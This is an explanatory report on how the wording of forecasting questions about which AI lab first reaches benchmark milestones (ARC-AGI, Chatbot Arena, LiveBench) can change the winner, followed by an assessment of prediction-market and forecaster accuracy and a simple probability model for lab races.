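Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a claim to being first to 85% on ARC-AGI-2, although nobody disputes the scores. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, which reaches 85% only if rounded. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored exactly 85.0%, so it wins if the criteria require "at least 85%" without rounding. If they require "more than 85%", Anthropic probably wins with Claude Fable 5's 89.2%.

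Whoever writes a forecasting question has to settle many details like this one, ideally before anyone knows which lab each choice would favor.

### Self-reported or verified scores

Either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could count as the first lab to reach a gold-medal score at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, depending on whether the resolution criteria require official grading. A gold medal in the contest, which is for school students, took 35 points out of 42 that year. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35, according to three former medalists it had asked to grade the answers. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, but the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded its answers. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had waited because the organizers wanted independent experts to verify results first.

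OpenAI was first if a lab's own announcement is enough, and Google DeepMind was first if the organizers must confirm the score. If the model must be publicly available, neither lab had won by the end of July, because both used unreleased systems.

Requiring verification can also exclude a strong competitor, because a lab cannot win if the maintainer never tests its model. The maintainer of ARC-AGI-3, for example, never tested Fable 5.

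### Unreleased models, attempts and cost

OpenAI showed a preview of its o3 model in December 2024, months before selling anything under that name. ARC Prize got the preview's two ARC-AGI-1 scores, 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% far over it, by sampling six and 1,024 answers per task. The winner of the race to 85% depends on whether expensive runs and previews count:

| Rule | First lab to 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | When |
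|---|---|---|
| Any verified score | OpenAI, o3 preview | December 2024 |
| Cost limit applies, previews count | Google, preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think | A few weeks before GPT-5.2 |
| Cost limit applies, previews excluded | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | December 2025 |

Applying a cost limit also requires a price for the run. OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the prices of other models, and it revised the estimate twice. In March 2025 it switched to o1-pro's price of about $600 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The 75.7% run used 33.5 million tokens, so its estimated cost became about $20,000, twice the $10,000 limit. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million, and the estimate for the same run fell to $2,680.

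The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview tested in December. OpenAI had trained the preview on most of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks and given it more computing power than customers could get. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. A forecaster who relied on the December score would have badly overestimated the released model.

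At high effort, the released o3 answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. If missing answers count as wrong, its score was about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off the leaderboard, partly because the tasks it finished first tended to be easier. A question about reaching 80% could have resolved either way, depending on how its rules treated missing answers.

Meta caused a similar problem on the Arena the same month, when its high-ranking Llama 4 entry was not the version the public could download. The Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). A rule that a model must be "released" should therefore require the tested version to be the released one.

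### Who gets credit for a combined system

When ARC Prize published the o3 preview's scores, it mentioned that a large ensemble of entries from its public competition could score 81% on that competition's private tasks. The ensemble combines the answers of programs from many teams, so if it counted, a question about the first lab to reach 80% would have no obvious winner.

The same problem arises in a simpler form when one lab fine-tunes another's model, which means training it further, often for a particular purpose. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported the August standings on the coding section of LiveBench, a benchmark whose maintainers regularly rewrite the questions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ninth with 81.45, while Smaug-Agentic, a version of Kimi K3 fine-tuned by Abacus.AI, was fifth with 82.47. If credit goes to the lab that trained the original model, Moonshot moves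 from ninth to fifth.

The prediction market Kalshi let traders bet on which of nine companies would lead that ranking at the end of 2026, and Abacus.AI was not one of them. According to 商傳媒, all nine contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company wins. Polymarket, another prediction market, usually offers "Other" as an answer, so traders can bet on an unlisted company.

Arena has changed its rules on which models qualify. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, accepted any model that was generally available to the public. The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* accepts only "first-party foundation models", which appears to rule out fine-tuned versions of another company's model. The new rule does not affect harnesses that outsiders build around a lab's model, which caused the argument over ARC-AGI-3.

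### Which date counts

A lab may finish a test, announce the score, release the model and appear on the leaderboard on four different days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that Opus 5 joined the main text leaderboard on 27 July and Sol on 31 July. If both models had passed a milestone on that leaderboard, OpenAI would have won by release date and Anthropic by listing date.

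Delays of this kind are partly unavoidable on the Arena, which requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. They also vary a lot. The delay was 22 days for Sol and three days for Opus 5.

A rule that compares only dates would need a tie-break if two labs reached the milestone on the same day. Singh and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 both reached the top of the Arena on 4 March 2025.

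### Rounding, ties and error margins

The Netflix Prize shows how much these details can be worth. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for predicting its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. The measure was root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical size of a mistake, so lower was better and the target was 0.8572. Once one team had passed the target, the others had 30 days to beat it. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, give the final results from July 2009:

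| Team | Public leaderboard | Hidden test set | Hidden test set, six decimals | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 0.8567 | 0.856704 | 20 minutes earlier |
| The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 0.8567 | 0.856714 | 20 minutes later |

The Netflix Prize rules ranked teams by their scores on a hidden test set, rounded to four decimals, and broke ties in favor of the earlier submission. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and The Ensemble tied, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it submitted first. The Ensemble would have won if the rules had used the public leaderboard. It would also have won if it had submitted half an hour sooner, even though its predictions on the hidden test set were very slightly worse. If scores had been rounded to six decimals, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos would have won regardless of submission times.

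Some question writers may prefer to ignore differences this small and require a clear margin. On a test with *n* tasks, the standard error of a score *p* is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The o3 preview scored 87.5% on 100 tasks. The standard error of that score is 3.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 81% to 94%. A rule that required the whole interval to be above 85% would have rejected the score even without a cost limit. Such a rule rewards clear wins, but it delays the result and requires everyone to agree on how to calculate the interval.

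Without a margin, chance can decide the question. The two identical copies that Singh and colleagues submitted to the Arena scored 1052 and 1069, so only one would have passed a milestone of 1060.

### How style control changes the Arena ranking

Voters on the Arena tend to prefer long answers with neat formatting. Style control is an adjustment that tries to remove this advantage. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started the leaderboard, explains how it works. LMSYS added four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. With a single measure, the formula is

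chance that A wins = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference).

LMSYS calculates the style difference for length as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), then rescales it. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. LMSYS fits γ together with the models' strengths, so γ accounts for the part of the voting pattern that correlates with style. The leaderboard then ranks the models by strength alone.

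Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for the other three. In an otherwise even contest, one extra unit of length on the rescaled measure raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, as much as a 43-point rating lead would.

On the overall leaderboard of August 2024, style control moved OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from sixth to 11th and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 16th to tenth. In the category for hard prompts, it moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro into a tie for first with OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, which had been alone at the top.

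Neither version is simply the correct one. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may also be better, for example when a model explains its reasoning, so the adjustment could remove credit for some real quality.

### Polymarket's Arena rules

Polymarket ran two markets on which company would lead the Arena at noon Eastern Time on 30 June 2026. *Which company has best AI model end of June?* used the ranking with style control off, while *Which company has top AI model end of June? (Style Control On)* used the ranking with it on. Despite their similar titles, the two markets could have had different winners.

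Both markets ordered models by rank, broke ties by Arena score, including any hidden decimals, and broke any remaining ties alphabetically by company name. An invented leaderboard, which adds a fourth lab, Dogwood, to Alder, Birch and Cedar, illustrates how each step can affect the result. Every score on it is uncertain by six points either way.

| Lab | Score, style control off | Score, style control on |
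|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1494.1 | 1488.0 |
| Birch | 1499.8 | 1491.5 |
| Cedar | 1500.3 | 1490.2 |
| Dogwood | 1492.7 | 1496.4 |

Each lab can win:

- **Cedar** wins under the June rules with style control off, because it has the highest unrounded score.
- **Birch** wins if the rules use whole numbers, because it and Cedar both have 1500 and Birch comes first in the alphabet.
- **Alder** wins if labs with overlapping ranges share first place and the alphabet breaks the tie.
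- **Dogwood** wins with style control on.

The whole-number case is realistic. Polymarket's rules for December 2025, as given in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, broke ties in Arena score alphabetically and didn't mention hidden decimals. That market resolved to Google. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model at the end of June 2026?* has similar wording for the June market, so anyone who read the rules there would have missed the newer tie-breaks.

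Sorting by rank before score cannot change which model comes first. Arena used to let models share a rank when their uncertainty ranges overlapped. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole range was above its own. No model's range can be entirely above the highest scorer's, so the highest scorer always had rank 1, and the score tie-break then put it first. Arena now gives every model a unique rank based only on its score, which leads to the same winner. Sorting by rank first would matter if ties on rank were broken alphabetically without comparing scores.

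The alphabetical rule now applies only if two companies' scores are identical to the last decimal. That should almost never happen, but the rule guarantees an answer.

### What private testing does to Arena scores

In "The Leaderboard Illusion", Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main Arena before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for tasks with images.

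Part of the gain from releasing only the best variant is luck, because the highest of several uncertain scores is usually too high. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* points, the best of 10 variants will beat the average by about 1.5*s*, the best of 20 by 1.9*s* and the best of 50 by 2.25*s*. The researchers and the Arena disagree mainly about the size of *s*.

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with a simulation but reported two inconsistent results: about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. These imply standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of only 5, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in.

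The best real evidence comes from a small experiment in which Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of the same model with slightly different strengths. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. Each score was uncertain by roughly 20 to 30 points, so the 38-point gap could be partly noise, but the experiment suggests that a lab can gain more than 11 points when its variants differ.

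Arena considers that kind of gain legitimate because it thinks a good benchmark should help labs find their best models. Willison (2025) objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that labs could still withdraw weaker variants without revealing their scores, which he thinks encourages them to tailor models to voters' tastes.

If a question resolves in favor of the first lab to reach a score, a model can win through a lucky gain that later fades, such as a score that is 11 points too high for one week.

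The Arena has since made some changes. In its reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the lab had tested more than 10 models in parallel. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records a broader rule from September 2025: any model a lab has tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes. The Arena also now publishes a list of retired models. A lab that offers a model on the Arena shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the Arena and public versions are identical.

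Labs may still test several variants, and the Arena still sends them the results privately without publishing the scores of variants they withdraw. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each lab to a fixed number of variants, perhaps three at a time. The only limit mentioned in the Arena's policy is its system's capacity.

### When scores or leaderboards change

US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, 商傳媒 reported. Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July 2026 with new safety filters. On 12 July the Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward, but it did not announce the same change for the main text leaderboard. If Fable 5 had reached a milestone on the code leaderboard in June, the votes behind that result would no longer count.

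The Arena also revises the scores of many models at once. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new type of contest that starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. It warned that scores might shift slightly over the following month as it added older votes of this kind. The new votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat, so the Arena adjusted its formula for both biases.

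Other benchmarks change their tasks as well as their scoring formulas. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of several ARC-AGI-3 games dated the same day as the April scoring change.

A question writer can either accept revisions or freeze the result. Kalshi's LiveBench contract ignores any revision after the deadline, which gives a quick and final answer but could let an error decide the result. Accepting every later revision is worse for a "first lab" question, because the result might never be final. For example, ECI refits reversed the order of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro weeks after both models went on sale.

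Leaderboards can also add new kinds of entries. On 30 July, Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announced AutoEvals, which rank models without direct votes, using software trained to predict users' preferences. By September, Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 14?* excluded any model marked "AutoEval".

That market listed specific models rather than companies, and Polymarket promised not to add any after the market opened on 3 September. The Arena listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 11 September, three days before the deadline. Astra was not one of the market's named models, so a win for it would have counted as "Other", the same result as a win for an unknown startup's model.

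Polymarket has also changed what happens to its markets if the Arena shuts down permanently. In the June markets, it would have used "another resolution source", without saying which. Different rankings often have different leaders, so that choice could have decided the winner. The September market would have resolved to "Other". That rule is clear in advance, but a bet on the leader loses if the website closes.

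### A model text for a "first lab" question

Polymarket's question *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* specifies the leaderboard, scores with style control off, and a deadline, and its possible answers include "Other" and "None in 2026". But it does not cover a score of 1549.6 that rounds to 1550, a preliminary score that later falls, or two companies that pass 1550 in the same update.

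This text, for an invented benchmark, covers those cases and most of the others:

> The winner is the first lab whose own publicly available model appears on Benchmark X's official leaderboard with a score of 70% or higher between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (UTC). The maintainer must have run the test with its standard harness, one attempt per task, at a listed cost of at most $10,000. Other developers' systems and fine-tuned versions do not count. The most precise published score counts, regardless of error margins. If two labs qualify on the same day, the one with the higher score wins, or they split the win if their scores are equal. Only corrections made within 14 days of the listing can change the result. If the maintainer changes the tasks or scoring, new listings follow the new rules. If no lab qualifies, or the leaderboard closes first, the answer is "None".

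Requiring the model to be "publicly available" excludes research previews. Dating the milestone by when the result is listed can favor a lab whose model the benchmark's maintainer tests quickly, but anyone can check the listing date, unlike the date of a private test.

The testing conditions rule out self-reported scores and very expensive runs. "Listed cost" means the maintainer's figure on the day of the listing, so a later price change cannot disqualify a winner. If the benchmark has its own limits on cost and attempts, the question should copy them.

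Excluding systems built outside the labs keeps the question about labs. Crediting the lab that trained a system's underlying model would also work, but it needs an extra rule for systems that combine models from several labs.

A score of 69.96% does not meet the 70% threshold if the maintainer publishes the second decimal. The resolution criteria ignore error margins because, on a test with 100 tasks, requiring the whole 95% interval to be above 70% would raise the score needed to about 78%.

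**Ties.** Splitting the win is fairer than using the alphabet. On a site that cannot split a payout, the earlier release date could decide.

Waiting two weeks gives the maintainer time to fix an obvious mistake. A question about the Arena should also exclude scores tagged "preliminary", since new votes may take more than two weeks to arrive.

Forecasters need to allow for the maintainer changing a benchmark's tasks or scoring partway through the year, which may make the milestone easier or harder to reach. Outsiders usually cannot recalculate scores on a private test, so they have to follow the new version.

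The list of answers should include "None", in case no lab wins, and "Another lab", in case the winner isn't listed. "None" also avoids an argument over which leaderboard should replace the original if it becomes unavailable.

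## How well have forecasters and markets picked the leading lab?

Forecasters have usually done slightly better than random guessing. Prediction markets have mostly favored whichever lab was already ahead, an approach that fails when the lead changes. By 12 January 2026, traders in Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* had given Google a 79% chance and Anthropic 4%. By mid-February, Anthropic had the top-scoring model on the Arena.

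### How to score a forecast with several answers

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each possible answer, take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the answer was correct or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. Then add up the squares:

Brier score = Σ (probability − outcome)².

A perfect forecast scores 0. Putting 100% on a wrong answer scores 2, so lower is better.

Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) drew 23 forecasters, and their favorite narrowly lost the contest, which was based on ARC-AGI-2.

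| Answer | Crowd's final forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29% | 0 | 0.084 |
| Another organization | 28% | 1 | 0.518 |
| Google | 17% | 0 | 0.029 |
| Anthropic | 9% | 0 | 0.008 |
| xAI | 9% | 0 | 0.008 |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 0 | 0.004 |
| Meta | 3% | 0 | 0.001 |
| Total | 101% (rounding) | 1 | 0.652 |

Most of the score comes from the crowd giving the winning answer only 28%. The crowd may have been thinking of the wrong competition. This contest ran on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, and its winners had to meet licensing obligations. A company that sells access to its best model had little reason to enter, yet the crowd gave the six named labs a combined 73%.

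### Two baselines to beat

The first baseline gives every answer equal odds. With *n* answers, it always scores 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.857 for seven answers. The Good Judgment Open crowd therefore beat this baseline even though its favorite lost.

The second baseline assumes that the current leader stays ahead. In its simplest form, the forecaster puts 100% on the leader and scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong. With four labs, this beats equal odds, which score 0.75, only if the leader stays ahead more than 62.5% of the time. On the ECI, the same lab led one month later in 73% of cases, so the rule would average 0.54. After three months the rate was 54%, and the rule would average 0.92, worse than equal odds.

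A less confident version gives the leader its retention rate and splits the rest equally among its rivals. At one month, the leader gets 73% and each of the other three labs gets 9%. If past retention rates hold, the average score is 0.44 at one month and 0.64 at three months. Forecasters who cannot beat those scores would do as well by looking up the leader and the retention rate.

### Questions about one benchmark

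Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab* (2024) asked who would have the top publicly available model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The question opened in March 2024 and drew 44 forecasters. OpenAI won. Forecasters gave Anthropic a 26.7% chance and Google DeepMind 16%, which leaves at most 57.3% for OpenAI if the answers added up to 100%. If OpenAI had the full 57.3%, the forecast's Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.28, compared with 0.67 for equal odds among the three labs. That is a good result, though less impressive if the forecasters settled on those numbers late in the year.

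The Manifold market on ARC-AGI-3 did only a little better than equal odds four months before the result, scoring 0.62 against 0.75.

A Polymarket contract pays $1 if the outcome it names happens, so people read a price of 79 cents as a 79% chance. Anthropic won Polymarket's market on which company would first reach 1500 on the Arena. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, lists several purchases of the winning contract at 99.6 to 99.9 cents. Those prices would score almost perfectly as forecasts, but the traders presumably already knew the answer when they bought.

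The follow-up market is on the first company to reach 1550 in 2026. Prices in June suggested that traders did not expect the next big Anthropic release to settle it. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31?* lists prices from related markets, which gave the next Claude Mythos model a 97% chance of starting at 1530 or higher but only a 3% chance of starting at 1540 or higher.

### Polymarket's monthly markets

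Polymarket also runs a monthly market on which company will lead the Arena's text ranking at the end of the month. In the second half of 2025, the leader rule was hard to beat. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led in late July, and Google won the August market, even though OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and took the ECI record with it. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows that one trader paid an average of 52 cents for OpenAI's losing contract. Anyone who bought it because GPT-5 was the most capable model overall was relying on the wrong ranking.

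Google kept winning the monthly markets. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* and *Which company has best AI model end of November?* both list Google as the winner, and Orrery's *The market moved* put Google's December contract at 100 cents. The blunt leader rule scored a perfect 0 in the three months for which the previous month's leader is known (August, November and December).

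Nobody seems to have published month-ahead prices and final results together, so it isn't possible to calculate a proper average score for the markets. Some early prices are available. Mousterou (2025) gives those for January 2025, *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of April* gives those for April 2026, and Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August* gives those for August 2026. The June prices come from Polymarket, and the October prices come from *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026).

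| Market for the end of | Time before the end | Favorite | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 4 weeks | Google, 83% | OpenAI, 13% |
| March 2026 | At least 11 weeks | Google, 79% | xAI, 10% |
| April 2026 | 1 week | Anthropic, 71% | – |
| June 2026 | 4 weeks | Anthropic, 80% | Google, 15% |
| August 2026 | 2 weeks | Anthropic, 97% | OpenAI, 2% |
| October 2026 | 18 days | Google, 70% | Anthropic, 23% |

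The March prices were the worst of these. If Anthropic was still ahead on 31 March, they score 1.57, where lower is better. Equal odds among the 11 listed companies would have scored 0.91, and betting everything on Google would have scored 2. Traders had noticed that Google was ahead, but a 79% chance that it would lead at the end of March was far too high with almost three months of new releases to come. By late May, Google's chance of leading at the end of that month was down to 0.5%, according to *Will Google have the best AI model at the end of May*.

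Four weeks before the end of June, traders gave Anthropic an 80% chance of winning. Those prices score 0.06 if Anthropic won and 1.37 if Google did (lower is better), while a rule that gives the current leader a 100% chance scores 0 if the leader wins and 2 if it loses. Over many similar markets, the prices would beat the rule if the leader lost more than about 9% of the time. Leaders on the ECI lost their place within a month at three times that rate, so some caution was sensible.

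The October market shows that a near-certain favorite can lose that position within two months. In mid-August, traders gave Anthropic a 97% chance of being the leading lab at the end of that month. On 13 October, the date of Gemini 4 Argon's result on ARC-AGI-3, Google was the clear favorite. OpenAI was below 1%, six weeks after GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach 50% on that benchmark. Meta's price rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched its Muse Wonder models, roughly the right increase for a release from a distant rival.

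Over this period, labs seem to have held the Arena lead for much longer than the 35 days Smith reported for individual models. Google won every settled market with an available result from August to December 2025, and Anthropic was the favorite from April to August 2026.

### When traders and a panel disagree

Kalshi traders also seem to follow the current ranking, at least in the market on which company will lead LiveBench's coding average at the end of 2026. In late August, 商傳媒 reported that they were paying nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, whose Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by two points. But the median forecasts from a panel of eight forecasters were 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI.

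The panel focused on what OpenAI might release next. OpenAI had four of the top six models but had not released a version of GPT-5.6 under Codex, its name for coding models. Seven of the eight panelists named this missing release as the thing most likely to change the result. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that Kalshi doesn't list. The market closes on 31 December, and its result will be one small test of whether traders gave too much weight to a two-point lead.

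### A forecast based on five factors

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* tried to pick the leading lab at the end of 2026 from its strengths instead of its latest score. The forecasting company published it when GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the newest flagships. Its author ranked five labs from first to fifth on five factors and averaged the ranks:

| Lab | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | R&D automation | Average |
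|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average, thanks to its own chips and the data from Search, YouTube and Gmail. The author picked Anthropic anyway, arguing that the lab that got the most help from AI in its own research would win, and that Anthropic had built its strategy around this and was already seeing gains from Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic also had the best models with the least data, which the author took as strong evidence that data matters less than people think.

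Anthropic overtakes Google only if talent and R&D automation each get more than 1.75 times the weight of each of the other three factors. With a weight of *w* on each of those two and 1 on the others, Anthropic's ranks add up to 11 + 2*w* and Google's to 4 + 6*w*. At a weight of 3, Google and OpenAI tie for second, which is also where the author tentatively placed them.

A more basic problem with averaging ranks is that ranks don't show how far apart the labs are. The author called Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "effectively tied" on model quality, but the table still puts a full place between each of them. The order was also debatable, since OpenAI ranked third on model quality while its GPT-5.2 Pro held the ECI record.

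With less than a month of 2026 left, Anthropic still looks like a reasonable pick. It led the ECI on 1 September and shared first place with OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index that month. METR's heavily redacted October assessment gave some support to the idea that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But OpenAI won on ARC-AGI-3, and Google was the October favorite on the Arena. The forecast covered the quality of a company's AI systems "broadly construed" and named no leaderboard, so supporters of all three labs could argue that their lab had won. It also gave no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score.

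### Forecasting the score without naming a lab

People have been better at predicting the best score than at predicting which lab will get it. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what the best results on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Most respondents with AI experience were fairly new to the field, and the group as a whole expected fast progress.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
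|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 preview raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7% around the time of the survey, so those two forecasts were easier than they appear from the starting scores. Even so, it is impressive that the median FrontierMath forecast was within one point of the result. The large miss was on Cybench, where Epoch AI thinks some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend and others expected labs to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills.

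A good forecast of a benchmark score may not identify the leading lab. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, which is respectable a year ahead. But the gap that decided the winner, between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was 0.9 points, about an eighth of the forecasting error.

Older forecasts were much weaker. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Metaculus awards points on a logarithmic scale that gives 0 to a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average score on these questions was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved numerical questions.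 Neither prize money nor having more forecasters on a question seemed to help.

The 2025 group also guessed too low on four of the five benchmarks, but only slightly on two of them. They may have learned from the surprises of the years in between, since most of the older questions resolved before GPT-4 or soon after it.

### Prices with little money behind them

Market prices are less informative when few people trade. Google's contract for August 2025 had $2 million in volume and 3,554 traders. By June 2026, the market on which company would lead at the end of that year had attracted only $10,000 and 89 traders, according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*. Forecasters most need help with long-range questions, but few people want to lock up money in them for months.

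Small prediction markets can have implausible prices. Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* covers any company that tops the Arena at any point before the deadline. In May, traders gave Google 77% and OpenAI 41%. Those prices look plausible, and they can add up to more than 100% because several companies can succeed. But nine outsiders, including Baidu, Mistral and Amazon, each had between 7% and 11%. Alibaba's 9% came from a contract that nobody had traded. If the nine companies' chances were independent, these prices would imply a 58% chance that at least one of them would take first place. In the much larger June market, none of the nine had more than 0.3%.

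High trading volume can also be misleading. The November 2025 market had $7.5 million in trades, but only $833,000 of that was on Google, the winner. More than three times as much was on Mistral, which had no realistic chance. Many of those traders were probably betting against Mistral for a tiny, almost certain profit. Those trades do little to show whether a Google share should cost 70 cents or 85.

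A forecaster can check the dollar value of orders near a market price before relying on it. Orrery's *Will xAI have the #1 AI model at the end of July* found only $2,600 of visible orders behind xAI's 3% chance and warned that small orders could move that figure.

### Bets by people who know the release date

Which lab is first often depends on release dates, which hundreds of employees may know in advance. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The Information reported that four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, and that bets on the model had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

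There is firmer evidence of insider trading than a few such wins, which could be lucky guesses. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts. In the most striking case, 13 new accounts, all opened within 40 hours of the announcement of OpenAI's web browser, bet a total of $309,486 on its launch date.

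The problem extends beyond OpenAI and release dates. BGR's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* covers an employee who allegedly used company data to bet on search rankings.

Across Polymarket as a whole, a small group of traders seems to be responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a study of 1.72 million accounts that put this group at 3.14%. The study identified only 1,950 accounts as possible users of private information, so most of the group may just be good forecasters.

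It is hard to detect insiders from prices alone. Nechepurenko's method measures how much of a price's total movement happened before the news came out:

leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

If a contract opened at 20 cents, stood at 60 cents just before the announcement and paid $1, the leakage would be 0.5. The method produced a result for only 88 of 12,708 markets, and only 12 of those results held up when Nechepurenko slightly changed the assumed time of the news. Prices in "by this date" markets tend to fall as the deadline approaches and the event hasn't happened, which can hide informed buying.

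In markets on the leading lab, insiders could know more than the release date, since some employees may have seen private Arena scores that put their next model in first place. If they trade on this, the price becomes more accurate. However, the suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser came less than two days before the launch. A sudden jump in a lab's price may warn that a release is close, but trades made that late don't make the price more accurate a month ahead.

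## How do you calculate each lab's probability?

You can calculate each lab's probability by listing the releases expected before the deadline, giving each one a chance of passing the milestone, and working through them in date order. This method gives OpenAI about a 55% chance of being first to reach 95% by 5 June 2027 on Humanity's First Exam, a test of whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. There is about a 23% chance that no lab reaches 95% by then.

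### A race between two equal labs

The simplest model has two equally good labs that start level. The gap between their scores then moves at random, and each day's change is independent of the day before. If one lab leads at time *t*, the chance that it also leads at a later time *T* is

1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin √(t/T).

The formula follows from a picture:

1. Call the gap at time *t* X, and the change in the gap between *t* and *T* Y. Both follow bell curves centered on zero, and they are independent.
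2. Rescale X and Y to have the same spread, and plot each possible race as a point, with X across and Y up. The points form a round cloud, so every direction from the center is equally likely.
3. Suppose the first lab leads at time *t*, so X is positive. It still leads at time *T* unless Y is negative enough to cancel X. The races in which it leads both times fill a wedge with an angle of 90° + arcsin √(t/T).
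4. The second lab has a matching wedge on the other side. Dividing the two wedges by 360° gives the formula.

At the halfway point, arcsin √(1/2) is 45°. Each wedge covers 135°, and the two together cover 270° of the 360°, or 75%.

| Share of the race completed | Chance that the current leader leads at the end |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% |

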